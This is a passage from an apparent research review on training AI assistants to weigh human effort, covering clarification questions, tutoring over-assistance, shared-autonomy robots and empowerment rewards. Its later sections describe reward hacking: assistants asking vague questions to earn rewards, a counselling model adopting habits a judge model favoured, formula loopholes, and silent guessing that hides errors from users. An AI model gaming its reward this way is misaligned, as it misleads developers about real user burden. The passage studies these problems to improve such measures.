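| Average loss of task value | 0 points | 2 points |
| Total loss without repair | 3 points | 2 points |
| Total loss with repair | 3 points | 6.8 points |

The assistant guesses, so the person gets worse results and does 60% more work while the measured effort falls to zero. If the developers then raised *λ* to 6 to protect people's time, the assistant would guess even when it had only a 50% chance of being right.

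Even an assistant that counts everything will automate too much if *λ*, the weight on human effort, is too high. Suppose a person values a minute at one point, and the assistant's guess is right 90% of the time. The person loses 1 point by answering the assistant's question and an average of 1.8 points by letting it guess. With a *λ* of 6, the assistant would still guess.

In this model, the penalty makes the assistant automate too much only when the assistant's objective leaves out something the person cares about, or when *λ* is higher than the value the person puts on their own time. The model is very simple, so it needs testing against what assistants do and what people want from them.

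### Penalties that led to better questions

Some trained assistants support this conclusion. The PPP agent and CollabLLM were trained with effort penalties, but their rewards also gave some credit for useful questions, and both learned to ask about vague requests more often.

Questions can also shorten a conversation. *SpeakRL* (2025) trained language models to ask for missing information, using another model to grade their questions. The trained models completed more tasks in shorter dialogues.

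Assistants can ask users too few questions even when nobody is known to have penalised human effort. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested general-purpose reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they reply. The more the models reasoned, the fewer clarifications they requested. They may have used the reasoning to guess something only the user knew.

An objective can also leave out costs other than repair. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of several agents that share one person. It has separate costs for interrupting the person, for the time they spend answering, for an agent's own searches, and for each period that a task remains unfinished. In one example, an agent that buys supplies for a manager doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time. It can ask the manager or search the records of past orders.

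Searching spares the manager, but each failure makes another search less promising. If the records contain the answer with probability *p*, and a search finds an answer that is there with probability *α*, then after *k* failures the next search succeeds with probability:

*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)ᵏ ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)ᵏ)

With both probabilities at 0.5, the chance of success is 25% on the first search, 17% on the second and 10% on the third.

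Now suppose the manager usually takes half an hour to reply, and the agent has half an hour of other work to do on the purchase. The agent can finish in half an hour if it asks first, but needs an hour if it asks last. The manager spends the same time answering either way, so an objective that counted only the manager's effort would score both the same. Wang and colleagues show that having more work to do while waiting can make it optimal to ask sooner, even though the manager then receives more questions.

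They also show that an agent can't decide well when to ask the manager by looking only at its own uncertainty, because its question may delay one from another agent that needs the manager more. In simulations, a method that took this into account cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that people always answer correctly and that developers can put a number on every cost.

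### When the effort is the point

Learning is harder to protect than repair time, because lowering the effort weight may not help. Suppose a tutoring program can give a pupil either the answer, which takes 1 minute to read, or a hint, which leaves the pupil 10 minutes of work to solve the problem. Both lead to correct homework worth *V* points, so with an effort weight of *λ* points per minute, the objective gives *V* − *λ* for the answer and *V* − 10*λ* for the hint. The answer scores higher at every positive *λ*. If the objective also gave *G* points for what the pupil learns by solving the problem, the hint would score higher when *G* is greater than 9*λ*.

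Current models seem to tend to help too early. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (July 2026) tested four models as teachers on 1,500 problems, split equally between mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. The student was Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model that solved 43% of the problems alone. Each teacher saw the student's written reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once with a message.

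The teachers interrupted in 90% of episodes, on average after seeing only 18% of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 interrupted on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved without help. Of all the interruptions, 25.5% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 5.4% did the opposite. The teachers behaved similarly when told to intervene only if truly necessary.

Fifty people then took the teacher's role on 30 of the brain teasers. Half of the people saw the reasoning bit by bit, and half read all of it before deciding whether and where to step in. The table compares them with the models on the same puzzles.

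| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted while the reasoning unfolded | 94% | 74% |
| Share of the reasoning seen first | 24% | 74% |
| Interrupted with the full reasoning available | 71% | 79% |
| Point in the reasoning they chose | 57% | 63% |

When the full reasoning and the student's result were available, the models interrupted slightly less often than people. Much of their excess help therefore seems to come from how they act before they can tell whether a student will succeed. The student solved only six of these 30 puzzles alone, so frequent help was partly justified. The content of the messages is stronger evidence of over-assistance. While the reasoning unfolded, 14.2% of the models' messages revealed the full solution, compared with 5.4% of people's.

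The help did little for later problems. When the student tried related problems and could see the earlier exchange, its accuracy changed by −2 percentage points in mathematics, −4 in debugging and +4 in brain teasers, but none of these changes was reliable. The student also gained almost nothing from seeing the original problem and its own unaided attempt, so it may have been bad at learning from examples. In that case, better hints might not have helped either.

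All the students were simulated, including those the 50 people taught. Teo and colleagues' experiment shows that models over-assist in this setting, but because it did not test an effort term, it can't show whether penalising effort causes or worsens the problem. They suggest that assistants tend to optimise for short-term success, which could happen without an effort penalty if training rewards only correct answers.

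*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) provides better evidence of the effect on real people. In randomised trials with 1,222 people, AI assistance improved short-term performance on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension, but people then did worse without AI and were more likely to give up. The evidence is stronger than that from the EEG study of essay writing because the trials were much larger and measured what people could do unaided. Liu suggests that AI leads people to expect immediate answers, so they get less experience of working through difficulties. The trials did not compare assistants with different effort weights, but they show that an objective that counts only the time saved today can leave out a real harm.

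### Less work, less control

Research on robot arms shows that people may dislike help that saves them effort. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) asked ten people with experience in robotics to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup by steering an arm with two joysticks. The researchers compared two ways of helping. The "blend" method gave no help until the arm was close enough to an object for the system to be confident about the user's goal. The "policy" method helped from the start by moving in directions useful for several possible goals.

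The policy system minimised an expected penalty that grew with the time taken to reach the user's goal, plus a penalty for departing from the user's command, so its objective gave some weight to user control. People using it finished faster and moved the joysticks less, but they tended to prefer blend. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blend) to 7 (policy), although with only ten people this could be due to chance. One person disliked the feeling that the arm had "a mind of its own".

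People also changed how they worked. Some of those who preferred the policy system let the arm do most of the moving and made only small corrections to steer it to the right object. Others often pushed against the help. The system modelled users as ignoring the assistance when they chose their inputs, so it predicted neither response. Any effort term based on past behaviour could have the same problem, because people may act differently once they have help.

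*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) added a harder task. People used a joystick to line up a fork on a robot arm with a piece of food, and the joystick could control only two directions of movement at a time. The researchers recruited 23 people and analysed results from 22. Each person tried direct control, blend, policy and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the food itself.

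More automation generally meant less time and less joystick movement, and people felt less in control with each increase. This time they ranked policy above blend. Blend helped only about 31% of the time, usually after people had already done the difficult step of turning the fork downwards. But on average they ranked direct control above full autonomy, though not by a reliable margin. One person found autonomy the easiest but complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

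The two tasks suggest that people will give up some control when the work is hard and the help comes at the right moment, but that they are less willing to give up the choice of goal. Full autonomy in the feeding task removed both the steering and the choice. An objective that treated both as the same kind of effort would not reflect people's greater reluctance to give up the choice.

Later research found a similar conflict. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people steer a robot arm whose movement was a mixture of two commands:

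movement = *α* × robot's command + (1 − *α*) × person's command

At an *α* of 0 the person had full control, and at 1 the robot set the direction. As *α* rose, the arm took shorter paths but people felt less responsible for its movement. When people could set *α* with a dial, their average setting was close to 0.5 in 54% of trials. That doesn't tell us much about what they wanted, because the dial started at 0.5 and people often left it there.

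Collier and colleagues also cite a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries. The participants needed significantly less effort with full autonomy, but their average satisfaction was higher with manual control. They resemble the people who might depend on such a robot more closely than the mostly young adults in Collier's own experiment do.

People can keep control over a task without doing it themselves. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 21 people about four imagined household robots. Compared with a robot they steered themselves, people's sense of agency on a five-point scale was about 0.9 points lower for a robot that acted alone after they had taught it, and about 1.9 points lower for an autonomous robot programmed by the manufacturer. People wanted more control when the stakes were higher, such as when the robot prepared a snack for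 a child with allergies. The survey was small and nobody used the robots, but it suggests that an assistant could save effort without taking away control if people set its rules.

Developers can also penalise the assistant for taking over. Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, subtract *λ* from the reward whenever the assistant overrides the person's action. A higher *λ* leaves more to the person, which is the opposite of what a higher weight on human effort tends to do.

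One version of their method adjusts *λ* during training to meet a limit on how often the assistant may intervene:

new *λ* = old *λ* + step size × (intervention − allowed rate)

"Intervention" is 1 if the assistant overrides the person and 0 otherwise. With an allowed rate of 10% and a step size of 0.01, each intervention raises *λ* by 0.009 and each moment without one lowers it by 0.001. The changes cancel out when the assistant intervenes 10% of the time.

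In tests with simulated players of two video games, the methods intervened less and earned higher game scores than an earlier approach. But counting interventions is a rough way to measure control. A slight correction counts as much as a dramatic one, and help the person wanted counts as a loss of control. Someone still has to choose how often the assistant may intervene, and the right rate may differ between steering a fork and choosing what to eat.

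### Readiness to take over

People who supervise an assistant must also be able to step in when it fails, which takes both skill and knowledge of where the task stands. An experienced accountant may still need hours to work out what an assistant has done with a half-finished tax return.

Keeping up with the assistant's work takes effort that an objective may treat as waste. Suppose the accountant spends 2 minutes per return keeping up. The assistant fails on one return in 50, and taking over then takes 20 minutes if the accountant has kept up and 180 minutes if not. Keeping up saves an average of 160 ÷ 50 = 3.2 minutes per return, so it is worth the 2 minutes. If the assistant failed on only one return in 200, the saving would fall to 0.8 minutes and keeping up would no longer be worthwhile, unless a slow takeover caused other problems, such as a missed deadline.

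An effort term that covers a single conversation can't capture this trade-off if the failure comes after the conversation ends. The user simulators in these training methods don't either, because they don't model users losing practice or forgetting what an agent did last week.

Direct evidence is limited, and neither of the following studies tested an effort penalty. Javdani and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which people were less aware of the situation when an automated system assigned the tasks in a human-robot team. Liu's finding that people give up more easily after AI help also suggests that they may be worse at taking over from an assistant, though solving a problem unaided is different from taking over one that an assistant has left half finished.

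Asking people to approve more actions is not an easy solution because they may stop reading the requests, as Anthropic's coding study showed with dangerous commands. The 2 minutes help only if the accountant spends them understanding the return.

### Rewarding what people can still bring about

Instead of penalising effort, developers can reward an assistant for increasing a person's influence over what happens next. Researchers call this influence empowerment. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used it to train a coding assistant that finishes lines of code as a programmer types. They define empowerment as:

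empowerment = *I*(next action; future text | text so far)

The *I* stands for mutual information, or how much knowing one thing tells you about another. A programmer's choice of how to store customer records shapes the rest of the program, so it carries a lot of information about the future text. A closing bracket carries almost none, because anyone could have predicted it. The assistant should therefore write the bracket but stop before choosing how to store the records.

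Calculating empowerment exactly would be very difficult, so Ellis and colleagues use a shortcut. An action can't carry more information than its own unpredictability, and a language model can estimate how predictable a piece of text is. The method takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point, and finds the longest continuation that satisfies:

−log₂(probability of the continuation) < *η*

The assistant then learns to suggest that continuation and stop. With the threshold *η* set to 0.32, the whole continuation must have a probability above about 0.8. If the next three tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.6, the first two have a combined probability of 0.90, but the third lowers it to 0.54. The assistant would learn to suggest the first two tokens and leave the third to the programmer.

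The method needs no ratings from users and no guess about their goals. In tests with a simulated programmer, it raised the share of problems solved by an average of 192% compared with a simpler form of training. Ellis and colleagues also measured effort, by reducing the score of a correct program for every token the programmer had to read or write:

score = 0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

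A correct program that required the programmer to read 500 tokens and write 100 would score about 0.90, and an incorrect one scores 0. The empowerment assistant did best on this measure, although its training had no effort term. An assistant can therefore leave decisions to the programmer without giving them more work.

Eighteen people then spent 15 minutes working on Python problems with each of two assistants, in random order. Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B, but one had the empowerment training and the other was the original model with suggestions capped at 20 tokens.

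| | Empowerment | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| People who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The empowerment assistant showed each person about 9,000 characters and the original model about 27,000, based on the number of suggestions multiplied by their length. People may have liked having much less to read, whether or not the assistant stopped at the right decisions. A fairer test would compare the empowerment assistant with one that made equally short suggestions but stopped at random. People also rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from each assistant. These results don't show whether people wrote better programs.

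The shortcut also has weaknesses, because the predictability of text doesn't always show how much it matters to the person writing it. A programmer could give a variable any of a dozen names without affecting how the program works, so the name can be hard to predict but unimportant. A beginner may need to practise the routine loops that a language model predicts easily, so this objective can leave out learning, just as an effort term can. Ellis and colleagues tested it only on competition-style programming problems, and the programs they used for training came from a language model, not from people.

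Empowering one person can also reduce another's influence. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that moved boxes around a small grid for a user while a bystander pursued their own goals. They generated 100 layouts for each of four types of assistant. In 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the type, the bystander had less influence when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment than when it acted at random. The range was 49% to 96% when the assistant inferred and pursued the user's goal. The highest figure, 96%, came from an assistant that could freeze the bystander in place.

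In this simulation, empowerment harmed bystanders less than pursuing the user's goal did, but it still harmed them. In an office, the bystander might be a colleague who has to review the extra code that someone else's assistant makes possible.

In a further test, the researchers rewarded the assistant equally for the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among the layouts where the original objective had reduced the bystander's influence, this joint objective increased it in 52% and made no clear difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. As with the effort weight, the method can't determine how much of the user's progress to give up for the bystander, so someone would have to decide.

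## Can effort measures be gamed?

Gaming an effort measure means lowering the measured effort without reducing the person's real burden. This can happen without anyone intending it, because an assistant may learn to do it in training.

In the table, "observed" means researchers saw the behaviour in an experiment, usually one with simulated users. "Deduced" means only that a published formula or training setup would allow it.

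| What is exploited | How | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Work that the measure leaves out | Packing several questions into one message | Observed, but not shown to result from an effort penalty |
| | Guessing silently, so that errors surface later | Observed, with the same caveat |
| Gaps in the formula | Writing more once the penalty has reached its cap | Deduced |
| | Asking any number of easy questions | Deduced |
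| | Asking hard questions in runs that fail anyway | Deduced |
| | Making the user wait for hidden drafts | Deduced |
| The simulated user or judge | Asking vague questions that earn a reward | Observed in training |
| | Repeating phrases that a rating model favours | Observed in training, though not with effort ratings |
| | Asking more than a real person would put up with | Deduced |

### Fewer turns, more minutes

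Suppose the teacher from the first section asks for a trip budget without mentioning the transport. One assistant asks whether the class is going by coach or train, and then asks two short questions about the coach. Another asks all its questions in one message, which has to cover trains as well because the teacher hasn't yet said how the class is travelling. A third asks nothing and assumes train travel at the adult fare. The minutes in this example are invented.

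| | One question at a time | All questions at once | No questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the teacher | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Answering questions | 3 min | 6 min | 0 min |
| Reading the budget | 5 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| Fixing it the next day | 0 min | 0 min | 12 min |
| Total | 8 min | 11 min | 17 min |

The number of messages falls by three-quarters while the teacher's time more than doubles. Combining questions isn't always gaming the measure, since three unrelated questions in one message may interrupt someone less than three separate messages. But it adds work when an early answer would have made some of the other questions unnecessary.

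Current models often pack a lot into each question. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 incomplete tasks by removing information from tasks in three benchmarks, then let five models put questions to a simulated user. A language model checked the questions for faults. The table shows the percentage of trials with each fault, counting only trials in which the tested model asked a question.

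| Model | Badly formed questions | Needless questions | Too little clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 38% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77% | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52% | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45% | 8% | 31% |

Packed questions were the main reason for the high figures in the first column. Pu and colleagues tested the models without training them to save turns, so a turn penalty can't explain the packing in this study. But a developer who introduced such a penalty would reward a habit the models already have.

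To find out which models ask more than they need to, Pu and colleagues divided the improvement from being able to ask by the number of questions:

gain per question = rise in success rate, in percentage points ÷ number of questions

On one benchmark, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each solved 32 percentage points more of the tasks when they could ask questions. Sonnet's gain per question was 0.17 and GPT-5.2's was 0.07, so GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions to get the same improvement.

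Gain per question can be gamed too. If a message with three questions counts as one, a model can raise its score by packing questions together. It can also raise its score by asking too few questions, as a further test with Sonnet 4.5 shows. When its instructions described the user as present in a live session and waiting to help, the model asked 266 questions and completed 25.6 percentage points more of the work than it did without asking. When they described a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained only 16.7 points. The gain per question rose from 0.09 to 0.13, although the executive would have received worse work.

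Silent guessing looks even better when effort is measured by counting questions. On the software benchmark, when the instructions were complete, GPT-5.2 solved 88% of tasks in at least one of three attempts and Gemini 3 Flash solved 87%. When information was missing, GPT-5.2 asked for it in 81% of trials and solved 91% of tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked and solved 72%. Gemini 3 Flash took none of the simulated user's time, but a real user would have had to deal with its failures.

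The wording of a request can make an agent more likely to guess instead of asking. In a separate check, Pu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on office tasks and found a success rate of 30% when they deleted a detail and 19% when they replaced it with a vague phrase such as "the file". They suggest that an agent may ask about an obvious gap but guess confidently at what a vague phrase means.

### Loopholes in three formulas

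CollabLLM's token penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens for coding and mathematics, so a 6,000-token conversation receives the same penalty as a 2,000-token one. This matters mainly in mathematics, where conversations averaged more than 2,000 tokens both before and after training, even excluding the user's words.

Two complete conversations of those average lengths would get the same penalty. But CollabLLM's conversations became shorter, so there is no sign that it exploited the loophole. Training may still have favoured brevity because it also scored unfinished conversations, which were often shorter. In coding and document writing, the averages were well below the cap.

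Because PPP's bonus doesn't depend on the number of easy questions, the agent could in principle keep asking them without penalty, unless the simulated user had a preference against it. But Sun and colleagues found that the average rose only from 0.5 to 1.2 questions per session during training on the software task.

The way PPP limits its rewards leaves a larger gap. Like CToM, PPP scores each attempt at a task relative to the others, and its published formula is:

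score = (*R* limited to between 0 and 1 − average *R*) ÷ standard deviation of *R*

*R* is the total reward for an attempt. On the research task, a wrong answer earns nothing, so one question that makes the user look something up lowers *R* to about −0.5, and two lower it to about −1. The limit raises both totals to 0. An attempt that will fail can therefore lose only its small bonuses, however much work it creates for the user.

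Suppose four attempts all fail, with rewards of 0, 0, −0.5 and −1. The limit turns all four rewards into 0, but the formula still averages the original rewards, which gives −0.375. All four attempts then get the same positive score, so training would make even the most annoying one more likely. The actual training code may calculate the average differently, in which case all four would score 0. Either way, the penalties would not favour the attempts with better questions.

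The trained agent answered only about 27% of the research questions correctly, so this could have affected most attempts. It may partly explain why the effort reward improved the interaction score much less on research than on software, where a partly correct answer still earned partial credit. Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Hidden drafts add nothing to CToM's effort term, but the user may have to wait for them. In mathematics, the assistant can write up to 9,728 tokens of drafts and predicted replies before it shows a draft of at most 2,048 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, the hidden text would take over three minutes to generate, compared with about 40 seconds for the shown draft alone. Most rounds probably stay well below the limit, and the wait matters little if the user has something else to do. But an assistant could use the full allowance every time without penalty.

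CToM also caps its penalty for text length. It divides the length of all the assistant's text in a conversation by an allowance meant for a single turn, and ignores anything above that allowance. For writing, the allowance is 900 tokens, and Zeng and colleagues report that CToM's conversations averaged 960, so in many of them extra text no longer raised the penalty. The version trained without an effort penalty averaged 1,396 tokens, so the penalty may still have reduced the amount of text, perhaps because it also counts turns.

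### Questions that earn a reward

Developers who want assistants to ask useful questions may reward them for asking, which creates a different opportunity for gaming. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, reward an assistant when the user's reply affects what it does next. The training program takes the assistant's next action and calculates how likely the model was to produce it with the reply and without it:

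reward = average over the action's tokens of [log(probability with the reply) − log(probability without it)]

If an assistant asks for a travel date and books a flight for the date the user gives, the reply made that booking much more likely, so the question earns a high reward. But "Could you tell me more?" may also earn a high reward, because it can bring a long reply that changes the assistant's next action. An assistant could learn to ask that every time and leave the user to work out what information it needs.

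Kong and colleagues tested for this by separating targeted questions, which ask for a specific detail such as an order number, from vague ones. They also tested a version without their main safeguard, which they call a gate. The gate gives the question reward less weight when some attempts at a task score clearly better than others, because the task score can then guide the training.

| | With the gate | Without the gate |
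|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions, as a share of the most highly rewarded 10% of turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Vague questions, as a share of the same turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward for a targeted question | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Average reward for a vague question | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

Without the gate, vague questions earned more than targeted ones, conversations were 30% longer, and the average score across the benchmarks was lower. The gate reduced gaming but did not remove the incentive for it, because a vague question still earned more than half as much as a targeted one.

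The test also doesn't measure how much effort it takes to answer the questions. "What is your customer number?" counts as targeted, but someone may have to search through old emails to answer it. Kong and colleagues used only simulated users, which could always reply at once. On one benchmark, conversations could last up to 50 turns. A simulated user can answer the fiftieth message as readily as the first, but Anthropic's human testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts.

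### Pleasing the judge

Some training rewards come from a model that rates the assistant's replies, and these ratings can rise even as the replies get worse. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a counsellor's replies and rewarded it using a second model, which predicted which replies psychologists would prefer. The predicted preference rose throughout training, but the score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to an average of 3.39 near the end.

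By then, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start. Over 90% showed at least one of 20 habits that the researchers' method had identified as undesirable. One such habit is combining several questions into one, which a client has to separate before answering. Training on longer conversations with a simulated user did not prevent the problem.

A model that predicts workload ratings could have the same weakness, although the study did not measure effort. An assistant might learn to add "this will only take a minute" to its requests if that lowered the predicted rating, even though the phrase does not reduce the user's effort.

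The engagement score in CollabLLM's reward is a rating of this kind. In tests on document writing, CollabLLM scored 0.92 out of 1 for engagement and the original model scored 0.46. If the judge used in training scored them the same way, that difference would offset the length penalty for 4,600 tokens, nearly twice what the original model wrote in an average conversation. An assistant could therefore add a lot of friendly but useless text and still earn a higher reward. CollabLLM's conversations became shorter, though, and in the study with 201 people, 64% called it highly engaging, compared with 43% for the original model.

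### When real people disagree with the simulator

The same study suggests that an assistant can write fewer tokens without saving users time. One assistant was the original model with instructions to ask questions and be concise. With simulated users, it wrote 12% fewer tokens per document conversation than the original and got a higher engagement score. But Wu and colleagues, who trained CollabLLM, report time savings that imply real people spent about 6% longer with this assistant than with the original. One participant complained that it asked "the same questions over and over". With roughly 67 people per assistant, the extra time could be due to chance.

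The PPP agent asked almost no high-effort questions in simulation, but it asked real people more of them than the other agents did, even though participants could look at the full problem description and a correct fix. One possible reason is that a person has to find and understand an answer that the simulator can take straight from the description. The task may also have contributed, because participants wanted the agent to fix the software, while its training had covered only finding the functions to change.

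The same PPP agent's interaction score also varied by almost 15 points depending on which language model simulated the user. These scores can help us compare agents that face the same simulator, but we can't infer from them how much effort a person would make.

Kuo and colleagues compared simulated workload ratings with human ones on three tasks. The simulated ratings were far too low on two of them, so using them without correction would make those two tasks look much easier than people find them.

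An assistant can also adapt too closely to one simulator. On coding tasks, the word overlap between CToM's predictions and the simulated user's replies rose from 14 to 44 on a scale of 100. Real users vary more in what they notice and how they phrase it, so some of that skill at prediction may not carry over to them.

### How well the defences work

PPP's interaction score discourages silent guessing by counting a wrong answer to a vague request as high effort if the agent asked nothing. But an agent can avoid this rating by asking one easy question before giving the wrong answer.

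Once the trained agent had learned to ask a question in every vague software session, the rule could no longer affect its score there. Some of the agent's improvement may therefore come from always asking something, even if its wrong answers still left users with work to do. To fix this, the rule would have to count every wrong answer as high effort for the user, whether or not the agent asked first, and it would have to be part of the training reward.

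Effort measures would capture more if they included the work people do after delivery. A developer could record whether people reopen a finished document, undo a change or come back with a complaint during the next week. For the teacher's budget, that could reveal the 12 minutes of repairs that don't appear in the conversation log. It would still miss fixes made in another program and errors that nobody notices. Simulated conversations would need an extra stage in which the simulated user tries to use the result, for example by booking the trip with the budget.

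Reporting several measures separately also makes gaming easier to spot. In Zeng and colleagues' coding tests, a simpler assistant took about 2.0 turns per conversation, compared with 3.6 for CToM, but it never revised its first program when that program failed a test. Its average score in those cases stayed at 30, while CToM used the user's feedback to reach 46. A single combined score could hide that difference, depending on the weights.

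Separate reporting doesn't change what an assistant learns, because these training methods still combine everything into one reward. Keeping at least one measure out of the reward helps more. Baldo and colleagues could tell that their counselling model was gaming its reward because they also tracked a benchmark that wasn't used in training.

They then tried to stop the gaming as it appeared. Every five training steps, a language model read 32 replies and could add a penalty for a bad habit that the reward seemed to encourage. The benchmark score averaged 3.84 near the end of training with these penalties, versus 3.39 without them. But the method reacts only after a habit is common enough to notice. Replies beginning with "Okay" kept spreading until a penalty explicitly covered them. A similar method might catch packed questions or empty reassurance, but it would have more trouble with silent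 guesses, because the harm may not be visible in the conversation.

Testing with real people is the most direct check, as long as researchers don't rely on ratings alone. They can also time people and plant known errors. But these tests need many participants. The CollabLLM study had 201, which was too few to tell whether a 6% difference in time was real.
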